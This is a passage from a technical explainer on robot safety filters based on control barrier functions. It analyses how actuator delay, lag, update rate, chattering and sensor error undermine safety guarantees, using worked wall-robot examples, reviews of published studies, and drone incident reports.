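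A better method is to time the whole loop from event to motion. The engineer creates a sudden change that the sensor can detect and that should make the robot brake, such as an obstacle dropping into view. A high-speed camera films both the obstacle and the wheels, so there are no separate clocks to synchronise. The delay is the time from the event until the wheels first change speed, and the lag is the gradual change afterwards. The test must be repeated many times at random moments, because the result depends on where in the cycle the event falls. For a guarantee, the long delays matter more than the average.

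The car sometimes hit the track boundary when obstacles were awkwardly placed. Lopes and colleagues attribute this to steering limits and delays together, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

### Holding a command between updates

Suppose the wall robot has no delay and no lag, but its controller updates only every Δ seconds. At each update it measures the distance d and commands a speed of αd, which the robot then keeps for the whole interval. It covers αΔd, so the next distance is

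d_next = (1 − αΔ)d

The robot never passes the wall if αΔ ≤ 1, and passes it at the first step if αΔ > 1. With α = 2 per second, the robot does not pass the wall as long as the update interval Δ is at most 0.5 seconds. At 0.6 seconds, a robot that starts 1 m from the wall travels 1.2 m before the next update and ends up 0.2 m past it.

This limit is generous, and the robot stays safe within it even though it violates the barrier condition almost all the time. With Δ = 0.1 s, the robot starts at 2 m/s and is 0.8 m from the wall by the end of the first interval, where the condition permits only 1.6 m/s. A general proof that treats the excess of 0.4 m/s as a disturbance would guarantee only that the robot goes no more than 20 cm past the wall, by the formula D/α from the previous section. The exact calculation shows that the robot doesn't pass the wall.

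### Where the filter stops working

The wall example is too easy in one respect, because its input always affects h directly, so every update produces a useful limit on the speed. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which the input does not always affect h directly. Their filter had to stop a sinking quadrotor from reaching the floor. The safe set was an ellipse, with height on one axis and vertical speed on the other.

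Thrust affects the drone's height only by changing its speed. Because h depends on the square of the speed, a small change in speed has no first-order effect on h when the drone is momentarily at rest, so dh/dt doesn't depend on thrust. The barrier condition then holds for any command, and the filter passes the command through unchanged. In continuous time, the drone would leave that state at once and the filter would start working again. But a digital controller holds the unfiltered command until the next update, by which time the drone may be outside the safe set.

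The filter then makes a large correction, the drone comes to rest near the boundary again, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering". The barrier theorem assumes that the controller's output varies smoothly with the state. The filter's output may not vary smoothly near these states, so the theorem doesn't rule out chattering.

Brunke and colleagues simulated a drone with α = 1 per second and an update interval Δ of one millisecond, so αΔ was a thousandth of the limit for the wall. The drone still left the safe set. The unfiltered command was a constant −0.1, but the filter's output swung between −3.20 and 2.04.

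They then flew a Crazyflie, a 33-gram quadrotor, with a command that set the thrust 5 per cent below the drone's weight. It left the safe set without a filter and also with one. Near the boundary, the filtered thrust jumped between 14 per cent below the drone's weight and 37 per cent above it. They give the update interval as 0.167 s, or six updates a second. (A later experiment by the same group ran at 60 a second, so this may be a misplaced decimal point.)

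They propose three remedies:

- A penalty term in the optimisation pulls the command towards a backup controller, here simply hovering. The pull grows as the input's effect on h shrinks, and very close to zero the backup takes over completely.
- A rotation of the ellipse, by 30 degrees in these tests, moves the states where the filter is inactive to places where the original command does no harm. The designer has to check that the rotated set is still a valid safe set.
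- A set with straight edges replaces the ellipse. The designer chooses the edges so that the input always affects the distance to each of them.

| Filter | Simulation at 1 ms | Crazyflie |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | chattered and left the safe set | chattered and left the safe set |
| Penalty term | stayed inside, no chattering | stayed inside, slight chattering |
| Rotated ellipse | stayed inside, no chattering | stayed inside, no chattering |
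| Straight edges | stayed inside | briefly left the new, smaller set but not the original one |

The penalty term is the easiest to add to an existing filter, but it depends on a backup that is safe in the states where it takes over. Straight edges need no backup, but they excluded a large part of the original ellipse. Brunke and colleagues suggest that the long update interval or an inaccurate model may have caused the small violation in the last row. They report no repeated flights, so the results show that each remedy can work, but not how often.

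Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) show in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* that this problem affects every system whose input acts with constant strength and whose safe set is bounded and described by a single smooth h. They also work through the simplest case, a vehicle at rest on the boundary of an elliptical safe set. Any outward push takes the vehicle out of the set. A strong enough inward push does too, because the vehicle gains more speed than the ellipse allows. A shorter interval makes the excursion smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

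One solution uses two barrier functions whose inactive states do not overlap, so at least one always constrains the command. The longest update interval the analysis permits depends on how far the state can drift between updates and how sharply the filter reacts to that drift. The single-ellipse design's filter chatters, reacting so sharply that the design got no guarantee even at 10,000 updates a second. At that rate, the two-function design needed only a very slight reduction in its safe set.

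At 100 updates a second, the guarantee was lost because the smaller safe sets left the optimisation without a solution. Without the shrinking, the simulated robot still behaved much as before. On a real quadrotor at 60 updates a second, the filter with two functions kept the drone inside the safe set, but the filter with one did not. The theory therefore requires a far higher rate than the one that worked in the test, and at 60 updates a second the two-function filter has experimental support but no proof.

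### Acting on old information

Now suppose the controller updates continuously, but every command takes effect T seconds after the measurement behind it. The wall robot then moves according to

dd/dt = −α·d(t − T)

For the robot to settle towards the wall without passing it, the equation needs a solution that shrinks steadily, of the form e^(−rt). Substituting this gives α = r·e^(−rT). The right-hand side is largest when r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. A suitable r therefore exists only if

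αT ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Above this limit every solution oscillates, so the robot passes through the wall's position. As before, the equation doesn't model contact with the wall. With α = 2, the limit is a delay of 0.18 seconds. The table below is for a robot that starts one metre from the wall at 2 m/s and receives its first correction T seconds later.

| Delay T (s) | αT | Speed at the wall (m/s) | Distance past the wall (cm) |
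|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | never reaches it | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 4.1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 25.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 50.0 |

The overshoot grows quickly once the delay exceeds the limit. A delay of 0.2 s does almost no harm, but with a delay of 0.5 s the robot hits the wall at full speed, because the first correction arrives just as the robot reaches the wall. An update interval of 0.5 s with no delay would have been safe.

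A delay of 0.25 s is also less harmful here than a lag of 0.25 s, which carried the same robot 6.7 cm past the wall. A lagging robot's speed is a weighted average of all its past commands. Their average age is 0.25 s, but some are much older and were issued when the robot was further from the wall and was allowed to go faster.

Most robots have both a delay and an update interval. Just before each update, the robot acts on a measurement T + Δ seconds old, and α(T + Δ) ≤ 1/e is sufficient for the wall. Taken at face value, the small car's averages of 74 ms of delay and 40 ms of holding add up to 114 ms. If the car drove at a wall under the same rule, this condition would limit α to about 3.2 per second, and the car's speed to 0.32 m/s at ten centimetres. Any motor lag would lower these limits further.

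Lowering α is the simplest fix, and it requires only an upper limit on the delay, not a model of it. However, the robot must then move more slowly. For a car with a delay of one second, α could be at most 0.37 per second, so driving towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s would require a gap of 54 m.

### Predicting where the command will take effect

Predictor feedback chooses each command for the state the robot will be in when the command takes effect. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) combines it with control barrier functions. The controller takes the latest measured state, runs the model forward by the input delay, T seconds, using the commands it has already sent, and applies the barrier condition to the predicted state.

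For the wall robot the prediction is simple. The commands of the last T seconds are still waiting to take effect, so the controller subtracts the distance they will cover:

d_p = d − (distance covered by the commands of the last T seconds)

The controller then commands a speed of αd_p. If α = 2, T = 0.25 s and a robot one metre away has been receiving commands of 2 m/s, those commands will carry it another 0.5 m. This makes d_p = 0.5 m, so the new command is 1 m/s. Without prediction, the command would have been 2 m/s.

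The predicted distance d_p changes at the rate of the new command, dd_p/dt = −αd_p, which is the original equation without the delay. So d_p never reaches zero. The robot's distance T seconds later equals d_p, so it never reaches zero either, and the limit αT ≤ 1/e no longer applies. Molnar and colleagues prove the same result for robots with nonlinear equations.

To compensate for a delay of T seconds, the controller needs the current state, a record of the commands it has sent, the length of the delay and an accurate model. The guarantee also requires the robot to remain safe for the first T seconds, before the controller can affect its motion. For example, with a delay of 0.25 s, a robot 40 cm from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s would need 50 cm before its first correction took effect, so it would hit the wall whatever the controller did.

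An error in any of these inputs causes an error in d_p. If the delay is 20 ms longer than the controller assumes, the predicted distance for a robot moving at 2 m/s is 4 cm too large. If the robot runs up to 0.4 m/s faster than its commands, as in the previous section, the prediction can be wrong by 10 cm after a quarter of a second. If the error is at most ε, the filter permits a speed of at most α(d_p + ε), so the robot can go no more than ε past the wall. To keep the robot off the wall, the designer subtracts ε from the predicted distance. The general version by Molnar and colleagues likewise adds terms proportional to ε to the barrier condition. They note that these terms can keep the robot far from the boundary, and that longer delays usually bring larger errors.

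A varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one. Predictors for varying delays exist, but the controller has to know how the delay varies. One practical solution is to time-stamp every command and have the robot apply it a fixed time after the measurement. This makes the typical delay longer, but it makes the delay predictable.

### Obstacles that move

A robot can predict its own motion from its record of commands, but it has no such record for a pedestrian or another car. Molnar and colleagues simulated one car following another with a one-second delay, the upper end of the range they give for passenger cars. The filter kept the rear car's speed in metres per second below twice the gap in metres, the same rule as for the wall with α = 2.

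Without prediction, the rear car broke this limit even while the car ahead drove at constant speed. With a predictor that assumed the car ahead would keep its current speed, the rear car stayed within the limit until the car ahead braked at 2 m/s².

The third version assumed that the car ahead could brake at up to 2.5 m/s² at any time. Over one second of delay, its predicted speed could therefore be wrong by at most 2.5 m/s and its predicted position by at most 1.25 m. The filter subtracted both amounts, and the rear car stayed within the limit throughout. It kept slightly further back than necessary, because the actual braking was gentler than the assumed worst case.

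The allowance for position is ½aT², where a is the assumed braking and T is the delay, so it grows with the square of the delay. With an assumed braking of 2.5 m/s², the allowance for a delay of 0.1 s is just over a centimetre. The allowance is sufficient only if actual braking doesn't exceed the assumed value. Cars can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, which would require an allowance of 4 m for a one-second delay. If a designer assumes 2.5 m/s² to keep traffic moving, the guarantee doesn't cover an emergency stop.

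The same method kept a simulated Segway clear of a moving obstacle. With no delay, the Segway leaned back to pass under the obstacle. With a delay, it approached, reversed to make room, then leaned forward to pass underneath. The barrier condition produced both manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

### Delay combined with limited braking

A late response usually has to be stronger, and the brakes may not be able to deliver it. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, treat delay and braking limits together. Their controller chooses how quickly the acceleration command changes, rather than the command itself. This makes the command part of the state, so the designer can write a limit on acceleration as another barrier function, alongside the one for distance.

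The filter must now satisfy two conditions, which can conflict when the distance requires harder braking than the acceleration limit allows. Kiss and colleagues derive a test for whether any command satisfies both. In their car-following example, they also include the braking distance in h, which makes these conflicts less common.

The simulated car had a delay of 1.2 seconds and an acceleration limit of 1.96 m/s². It started 105 m behind a slower car. Without prediction it broke both limits, because it braked too late and then too hard. With an exact predictor it kept to both, and its speed and distance were the same over time as with no delay.

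Kiss and colleagues then set the delay in the predictor to 0.6 seconds, half its true value, and the car broke the distance limit. With extra terms that make the filter stricter near the boundary, it kept to both limits again. The theorem behind these terms guarantees that the car stays in the original safe set if the effect of the prediction error stays below a chosen level, and in a slightly enlarged set if it doesn't, as in input-to-state safety. However, the extra terms may make two otherwise compatible conditions conflict. The car in front kept a constant speed in both simulations, so neither tests an error in the delay together with an unexpected stop.

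### Delays that nobody has modelled

Sometimes the designer doesn't know the delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) proposes a filter that contains no model of it. The filter predicts the robot's state a fixed number of steps ahead, on the assumption that the robot holds the new command throughout, and applies the barrier condition to that predicted state. With a one-step horizon and a one-step delay, the command has no effect on the real robot within the horizon. A longer horizon makes the filter act earlier.

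In the first simulation, a vehicle with limits on position and speed had a delay of one step. The vehicle broke the limits when the filter predicted one step ahead but stayed within them when the filter predicted three. The second simulated a two-rotor aircraft in five-millisecond steps. The filter's model left out the time the aircraft needs to tilt before it can move sideways. The aircraft broke its limits when the filter predicted 8 steps ahead but stayed within them when the filter predicted 20 steps ahead for horizontal motion and 80 for vertical.

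The proof covers a robot that holds each command for the whole horizon, but the filter in the simulations chose a new command at every step, and its equations did not include the delay. Paredes Salazar and colleagues therefore offer a useful idea and encouraging simulations, but no guarantee for a robot with a delay. The designer still needs a rough upper limit on the delay to choose a long enough horizon.

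### Removing a lag by a change of variable

If the slow response is a known lag, there is an exact solution that is simpler than prediction. Chen, Molnar and Orosz, in *Lag-Compensating Control Barrier Functions for Feasible Safety-critical Control*, published in 2026, replace the state x in the barrier function with

x̂ = x + τ·dx/dt

where τ is the lag. For linear systems, x̂ obeys the equations of a robot with no lag at all. A filter designed for the ideal robot then works on the lagging one, provided that it uses x̂ instead of x.

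In the wall example, x̂ is d − τv, so the permitted command becomes α(d − τv). The robot that went 6.7 cm past the wall had α = 2 and τ = 0.25 s. It starts one metre away at 2 m/s, so d − τv is 0.5 m and the first command is now 1 m/s instead of 2. The robot then follows d = e^(−2t), exactly the path of the ideal robot. The new safe set, d ≥ τv, depends on speed as well as distance, which the previous section showed to be necessary. It includes a start at 4 m/s from one metre, where the filter immediately commands a stop and the robot coasts towards the wall without reaching it.

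For other safe sets, Chen and colleagues need an extra condition on the shape of h to show that the robot respects the original constraint as well as the new one. They also prove that if the ideal robot's filter never commands more than the actuators can deliver, the new filter doesn't either. In simulation, with a lag of 0.5 s and a limit of 8 m/s², their filter stayed within both the safe set and the limit. A common alternative, which builds a new barrier function from the derivative of the old one, stayed in the safe set but commanded more than 8 m/s².

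This method depends on an accurate τ and a good measurement of speed. It is exact only for a true lag. If the robot does nothing for a while before responding, x̂ only approximates the future state, and the designer has to treat the difference as a prediction error.

### Slow planning and fast reaction

Looking ahead takes computing time, so a filter that predicts well tends to update slowly. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a second, faster filter can make up for this. The predictive filter plans a short path that satisfies the barrier condition at every step. The reactive filter, which doesn't look ahead, uses the ε term from the previous section to correct the velocity command. In the combined version, the reactive filter corrects the predictive filter's output.

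Balls were rolled at a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that detected them with its own laser scanners, and a larger ball was rolled at a Unitree G1 humanoid. The table shows how often each robot avoided a collision.

| Trial | Predictive only | Reactive only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
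| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The combined filter performed best or tied for best every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the predictive filter's failures to its low update rate. They say the reactive filter failed because it doesn't look ahead and because its model doesn't limit the robot's speed, so a fast ball can require a movement the robot cannot make. On the Go2, the reactive filter did worse than the predictive one in every trial despite updating faster, which shows that a high update rate does not make up for failing to act early. The order was reversed on the humanoid.

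The trials do not isolate the effect of update rate, because the two filters differ in much more than speed. A clearer test would run the same predictive filter at several rates. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the number of trials only for another planning method, which failed all ten trials with the slow ball. If the other figures also come from ten trials each, the combined filter's lead over the predictive filter with three balls amounts to one trial.

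With three balls, the lowest barrier value in each trial averaged slightly below zero for the combined filter, although the robot avoided the balls 80 per cent of the time. The theorem for the combined filter covers tracking error and has the same main condition on λ as Cohen and colleagues' theorem. It assumes the current value of h is known, so it doesn't account for the time the robot needs to scan the scene and compute h.

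## Sensing error

A real robot never has the exact current value of h, because it computes h from an estimate of its state. Software produces this estimate from cameras, laser scanners, wheel encoders and other sensors. The filter checks the barrier condition at the estimated state, but whether the robot hits something depends on its true state.

### A reading that is 5 cm too long

Suppose the wall robot is ideal in every other respect, with no lag and no delay, but its sensor always reads 5 cm too long. Write d̂ for the reading, so that d̂ = d + 0.05. With α = 2 the filter permits a speed of 2(d + 0.05), and from a start at one metre the true distance follows

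d = 1.05·e^(−2t) − 0.05

The robot reaches the wall after 1.5 seconds, still moving at 0.1 m/s toward a point 5 cm beyond it. But the barrier value computed by the filter, 1.05·e^(−2t), is never negative, so the filter's log shows no safety violation.

Lowering α prevented the overshoot from lag and delay, but it does not prevent this collision. The robot hits the wall more slowly, but its stopping point is still 5 cm beyond the wall. Whether it collides depends on the size of the error close to the wall. A sensor that reads 5 per cent too long has the same 5 cm error at one metre, but its error shrinks as the robot approaches. With that sensor, the robot behaves as if it had a perfect sensor and an α of 2.1, and never touches the wall.

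Random noise does less harm than a constant error of the same size. Suppose the readings scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 5 cm, each independent of the last, and the filter updates 100 times a second. The errors largely cancel, and the robot settles around the wall's position with a standard deviation of about half a centimetre, so a margin of a centimetre or two covers nearly all of this variation. But this assumes that the robot can reverse. When a reading is negative, the filter requires the robot to back away, and a robot without a reverse gear can only stop. At the wall, such a robot moves forward on positive readings but never backs up on negative ones, so it is still moving forward at an average of 4 cm/s. Averaging several readings removes much of the noise but none of the constant error, and it makes the data older.

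### Which errors a bound can cover

Most of the theory describes sensing error with a single number, ε, the maximum distance between the estimated state and the true state. This description fits some kinds of error much better than others.

| Kind of error | Example at the wall | Does a bound cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every reading is 5 cm too long | Yes, if ε is at least 5 cm |
| Noise | Readings scatter around the true distance | Yes, if the scatter has a limit; otherwise only with some probability |
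| Missed object | The wall is glass and the laser passes through it | No, because there is no reading to correct |
| Wrong association | The filter takes a reading of a wall further back for the nearest one | Only if ε is as large as the gap between the two walls |
| Out-of-date map | Someone has moved the wall since the robot mapped the room | Only if the designer can limit how far things move |

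On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, workers had put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, so a map from the previous day would not have contained it. The first drone struck it at 9:49, and the second hit it while the crane's operator was assessing the first strike. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) concludes that either the drones' in-flight obstacle detection or the planning before the flight had failed. Amazon responded with more visual inspections for obstructions such as cranes. Adding a few metres to the assumed position error could not have replaced these inspections, because a safety filter can't avoid a crane that is missing from its model.

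### The measurement-robust condition

When the sensing error has a known bound, the safety filter can account for it. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduces control barrier functions that require a command to be safe for every true state within the error bound of the estimate.

The derivation starts from the barrier condition, with everything on one side:

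c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here L_f h is the rate at which h changes with no input, and L_g h is the effect of the input on that rate. The condition has to hold at the true state x, but the filter can evaluate c only at the estimate x̂. The effect of sensing error therefore depends on how much c can differ between x and x̂.

A Lipschitz constant answers this. It is a limit on how steeply a function can change: if a function has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two points a distance ε apart differ by at most Lε. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the constants for L_f h, L_g h and αh. If the estimate is within ε of the true state, then

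c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − (L₁ + L₃)ε − L₂ε‖u‖

The filter accepts a command only if the right-hand side is zero or positive. The ordinary barrier condition then holds at the true state, as long as that state is within ε of the estimate, so the original safety proof applies.

For the wall, L₁ and L₂ are zero and L₃ is α, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α(d̂ − ε)

With ε = 5 cm and α = 2, the filter lowers the permitted speed by 0.1 m/s. A robot whose sensor reads 5 cm too long now approaches the wall without reaching it. If the sensor reads 5 cm too short, the robot stops 10 cm from the wall, because the filter still applies the correction for a long reading.

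In more complicated models the condition is usually stricter than it needs to be, because it adds up three worst cases and there may be no single error in the state that produces all three. The term with ‖u‖ reflects the more uncertain effect of stronger commands. Because of this uncertainty, the filter can't always compensate for a poor estimate by correcting harder. A stronger correction helps only where the size of L_g h at the estimate exceeds L₂ε. Near the states where the quadrotor filters of Brunke and colleagues became inactive, L_g h is close to zero, and there may be no command that satisfies the robust condition.

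The 2020 paper also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. In a corridor with two identical doors, a camera image may fit two positions several metres apart, so the theorem does not apply.

Molnar and colleagues extended the condition to obstacles whose position and speed the robot knows only approximately. If the wall is a sliding door that closes towards the robot, the filter must subtract the door's estimated speed and the largest error in that estimate. With α = 2, an uncertainty of 0.2 m/s in the door's speed tightens the condition as much as one of 10 cm in its position. In a version of their car-following simulation with errors in both quantities but no delay, the robust filter kept to the distance limit, which the ordinary filter broke.

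### The Segway tests

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) reported the first hardware test in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Their modified Segway had to stay behind a line two metres from its starting point while its operator drove it forward at 1 m/s. A camera on the robot estimated its position by tracking features in the surroundings. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor measured its speed and tilt, and the team considered these measurements accurate enough to need no allowance for error.

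The camera's estimates were compared with those of a motion-capture system, and 0.4 m was chosen as an upper bound on the error. A Segway can't brake without first tilting its body, so both filters also used a simple backup controller that can always bring the Segway to a safe state.

| Test | Ordinary filter | Measurement-robust filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, position always 0.4 m too low | true position crossed the line after 3 s | stayed behind the line |
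| Real Segway, camera estimate | true position crossed the line after 6.7 s | stayed behind the line |

With the ordinary filter, the estimated position never crossed the line, as in the wall example. The robust filter has to solve a harder optimisation problem, but it still ran 250 times a second on the robot's own computer.

The comparison shows the effect clearly but does not establish the guarantee for this Segway. Cosner and colleagues derived some of the Lipschitz constants from the equations and estimated the others by taking the steepest gradient among states sampled in simulation. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so it gives a lower bound on the constant, but the theorem needs an upper bound. They also suggest relaxing the condition slightly whenever the optimisation has no solution, but the original guarantee does not hold while the condition is relaxed. The uncertainty of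 0.4 m is also a fifth of the distance to the line, and a robot with that much uncertainty could not work in a normal doorway.

Later work has tried to make the condition less conservative. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a different inequality and describes its guarantees as stronger than earlier ones. It also describes an alternative approach that uses the known behaviour of the estimator instead of treating each estimate in isolation.

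### Estimation error and limited inputs together

The robust condition requires earlier and sometimes stronger corrections, which the robot may not be able to make. When braking is limited, errors in speed matter too. A robot that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 67 cm to stop from 2 m/s. If its true speed may be 0.1 m/s higher than the estimate and its true distance 5 cm shorter, it has to start braking when the sensor reads about 79 cm. More than half of the extra 12 cm comes from the speed error.

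*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) treats the two problems together. At each update, its filter predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately, by running the model forward for a few seconds from the estimated state. Since the true state may differ from the estimate, the filter surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The whole tube must stay inside the constraint set and end in a small region where the backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

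The backup controller also has to work from the estimate, so its commands will be slightly wrong. Van Wijk and colleagues treat this error as a disturbance and require a backup controller that can withstand it. If the optimisation has no solution, the robot can then switch to the backup controller, which respects the input limits and keeps the true state safe. The earlier condition does not provide this guarantee.

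The faster the tube widens, the more the filter restricts the robot. The paper's general formula multiplies the current error by e^(Lτ), where τ is the time ahead and L measures how fast two nearby states can move apart. Its bound for linear models is much tighter. In one example, a vehicle controls its acceleration and must keep its position between −2 and 2. Over a two-second prediction, the general formula would widen an error of 0.2 to almost 1.5, leaving little room to move, while the tighter bound gives 0.48. As measurements accumulate, the estimator's error bound falls, so the tube narrows and the filter becomes less strict.

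The second example is a spinning spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 0.1 radians per second. Its gyroscope readings could be wrong by up to 0.01 and its initial estimate by up to 0.02. A backup filter that assumed the estimate was exact let the spacecraft exceed the limit, but the new filter kept it below the limit without exceeding the available torque.

Both examples are simulations, and the first omits some terms of the condition for simplicity. The theory also excludes model error by design, so an arm heavier than its model, like TOCABI's, would need a further allowance.

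### Where the error bound comes from

All of these results take ε as given. Molnar and colleagues say that a bound may be hard to find, but that conservative ones are usually available for sensors and estimators. For a linear estimator, van Wijk and colleagues calculate the bound from a limit on the noise in the raw readings, so that limit must still be known for the sensor. For the spacecraft, they assume a bound that shrinks over time.

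Researchers usually set an error bound as Cosner and colleagues did, by comparing the estimates with a more accurate system and choosing a number above the observed errors. But future errors can be larger than any seen in the tests, so they may exceed this bound. Conformal prediction uses errors from tests that played no part in building the estimator to compute a bound that holds with a stated probability.

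Suppose an engineer drives the wall robot at the wall 99 times, records the sensor's largest overestimate of the distance in each run, and sorts the 99 values. Say the 95th smallest is 4 cm. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible places in the order. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that the sensor error in that run stays within the bound ε = 4 cm. This method works whatever the shape of the error distribution and however the estimator works, which makes it attractive for neural networks. Van Wijk and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yang, Pappas, Mangharam and Lindemann that uses it to control a system from learned estimates of its state.

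A camera that takes 30 images a second yields thousands of errors in a few minutes, but neighbouring images tend to share the same error, so they do not count as thousands of separate tests. A 95 per cent bound on single readings would also be of little use, because the error would probably exceed it at least once in the hundreds of readings a robot takes on its way to the wall. Using the largest error in each run avoids both problems but requires many runs. A bound that holds for 99.9 per cent of runs requires at least 999 runs.

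The stated probability is also an average over all the conditions in the tests. Suppose nine runs in ten take place in good light and the rest in glare. If the bound holds in 99 per cent of the runs in good light, it can fail in 41 per cent of the runs in glare and still hold in 95 per cent of all runs. A designer who needs to know how often the bound holds in glare has to test that condition separately.

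The probability applies only under the conditions of the tests. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which navigated on Mars by tracking features on the ground with a camera, made a hard landing on its 72nd flight, in January 2024. Investigators think the most likely cause is that the ground was too smooth for the camera to provide enough information, according to Popular Science's *NASA is finishing its first off-world accident report*. An error bound based on earlier flights over rougher ground would have been much too small.

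The robot can also change the conditions itself. Suppose the engineer collects the 99 runs with a cautious driver who stops half a metre from the wall, then installs a filter with ε = 4 cm. The robot goes much closer, where the wall fills the camera's view and there may be nothing to track. A planner that looks for gaps has a similar effect. Among gaps of about the same width, it tends to choose one whose width the sensor has overestimated, so the errors in the gaps it chooses are worse than average. The remedy is to choose the filter and its ε first, then test the bound on new runs with that filter in control. If the bound is too small, the engineer has to raise it and collect new runs, since a different ε makes the robot move differently.

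### A humanoid beside a switch it must not touch

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, built a filter that depends on a map from the robot's camera. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset guided the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid towards one of two unpowered wall switches, and the filter had to keep the tool on the robot's wrist away from the other.

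While the robot stands still, its camera records about 900 colour and depth images. A person marks the switch cabinets, their handles and two areas of wall in the image, and software turns the cabinets and wall areas into boxes. The operator then selects the target, which the filter removes from the list of obstacles. A person therefore finds the objects and tells the two switches apart, and errors in these tasks are the kinds that a bound covers worst.

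The barrier condition contains no term for camera error. Liu and colleagues instead made the cabinet boxes deliberately large, put their front faces 2 cm in front of the fitted surface, and required the tool to stay at least 5 cm from every box. The map is fixed after that, so if someone moves the panel, the filter still calculates the gap from the old boxes and the joint angles.

In each of 12 attempts, the operator first tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately steered the tool towards the other switch. The robot operated the target in ten attempts and never touched the wrong switch. Both failures came after the operator changed the target, and the operator attributed them to the reach of the arm. In 11 attempts, the approach to the wrong switch made the arm return to its starting position, as intended. In the other, the tool moved past the edge of a box and the program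 could no longer calculate the separation, so the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened.

The smallest recorded gap was 49.04 mm, less than a millimetre short of the 5 cm limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the arm lagging behind its command. The measurement is good evidence about tracking but not about sensing, because the program measured the gap to a box in its own map. If the camera had placed the switch 3 cm too far back, the recorded gap would have been the same. The tool also touched nothing it shouldn't have in 12 attempts, made at two standing positions with several centimetres of allowance, and that result does bear on sensing.

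They tested out-of-date maps only in simulation, on a different task in which the robot presses a button with its finger. They moved the panel and ran the filter once with the old map and once with the correct one.

| Change to the panel | Old map | Updated map |
|---|---|---|
| Moved 30 mm sideways | pressed the button | pressed the button |
| Turned by 5 degrees | did not press the button | pressed the button |

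The old map caused a missed operation, but none of the four runs led to a forbidden contact. The test was mild, because the filter kept the hand 60 mm from the neighbouring buttons, twice the distance the panel had moved. A shift of 100 mm would have tested a map error larger than the margin.

The control loop also exceeded its limit of 20 ms per cycle in 461 samples. Cycles took about 9 ms on average, and the longest took 36.8 ms. As with the small racing car, the optimisation did not cause the delays, since it took only about half a millisecond. Late cycles probably did little harm here, because the filter sends joint positions, not speeds. An arm that receives no new position stops at the last one, whereas the wall robot would keep driving.

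### Two drones that shut down in mid-air

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed on 16 December 2024 while the company was testing new software in Pendleton, Oregon, but nobody was hurt. The first had dropped its package and climbed to 217 feet (66 m) when it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. DroneXL (2025) reports that the second did the same at 183 feet (56 m) four minutes later.

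RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) finding on the probable cause: "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. Amazon's MK30 drones measured their height with lidar, a laser rangefinder. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* summarises a Bloomberg report that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, and that false readings led the software to register a landing and switch off the motors. Bloomberg also blamed rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

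The NTSB's finding does not mention a mathematical guarantee, and Amazon does not appear to have claimed one, so this is not a case of a safety theorem failing on hardware. But a measurement-robust filter would not have prevented the failure either. The sensor reading put a drone on the ground when it was 66 m up, and the MK30, which drops its packages from about 13 feet (4 m), could not make a delivery if it had to allow for a 66 m error. Test data from before the update would not have helped, since the update changed how the sensor behaved. The second drone was not an independent check on the first because it ran the same software.

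A different kind of sensor might have caught the error. Earlier Amazon drones had "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon had removed them from the MK30. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) suggests Amazon may have done so because the MK30 no longer had to land in customers' gardens. Such switches can fail too, but rarely at the same time and for the same reason as a lidar.

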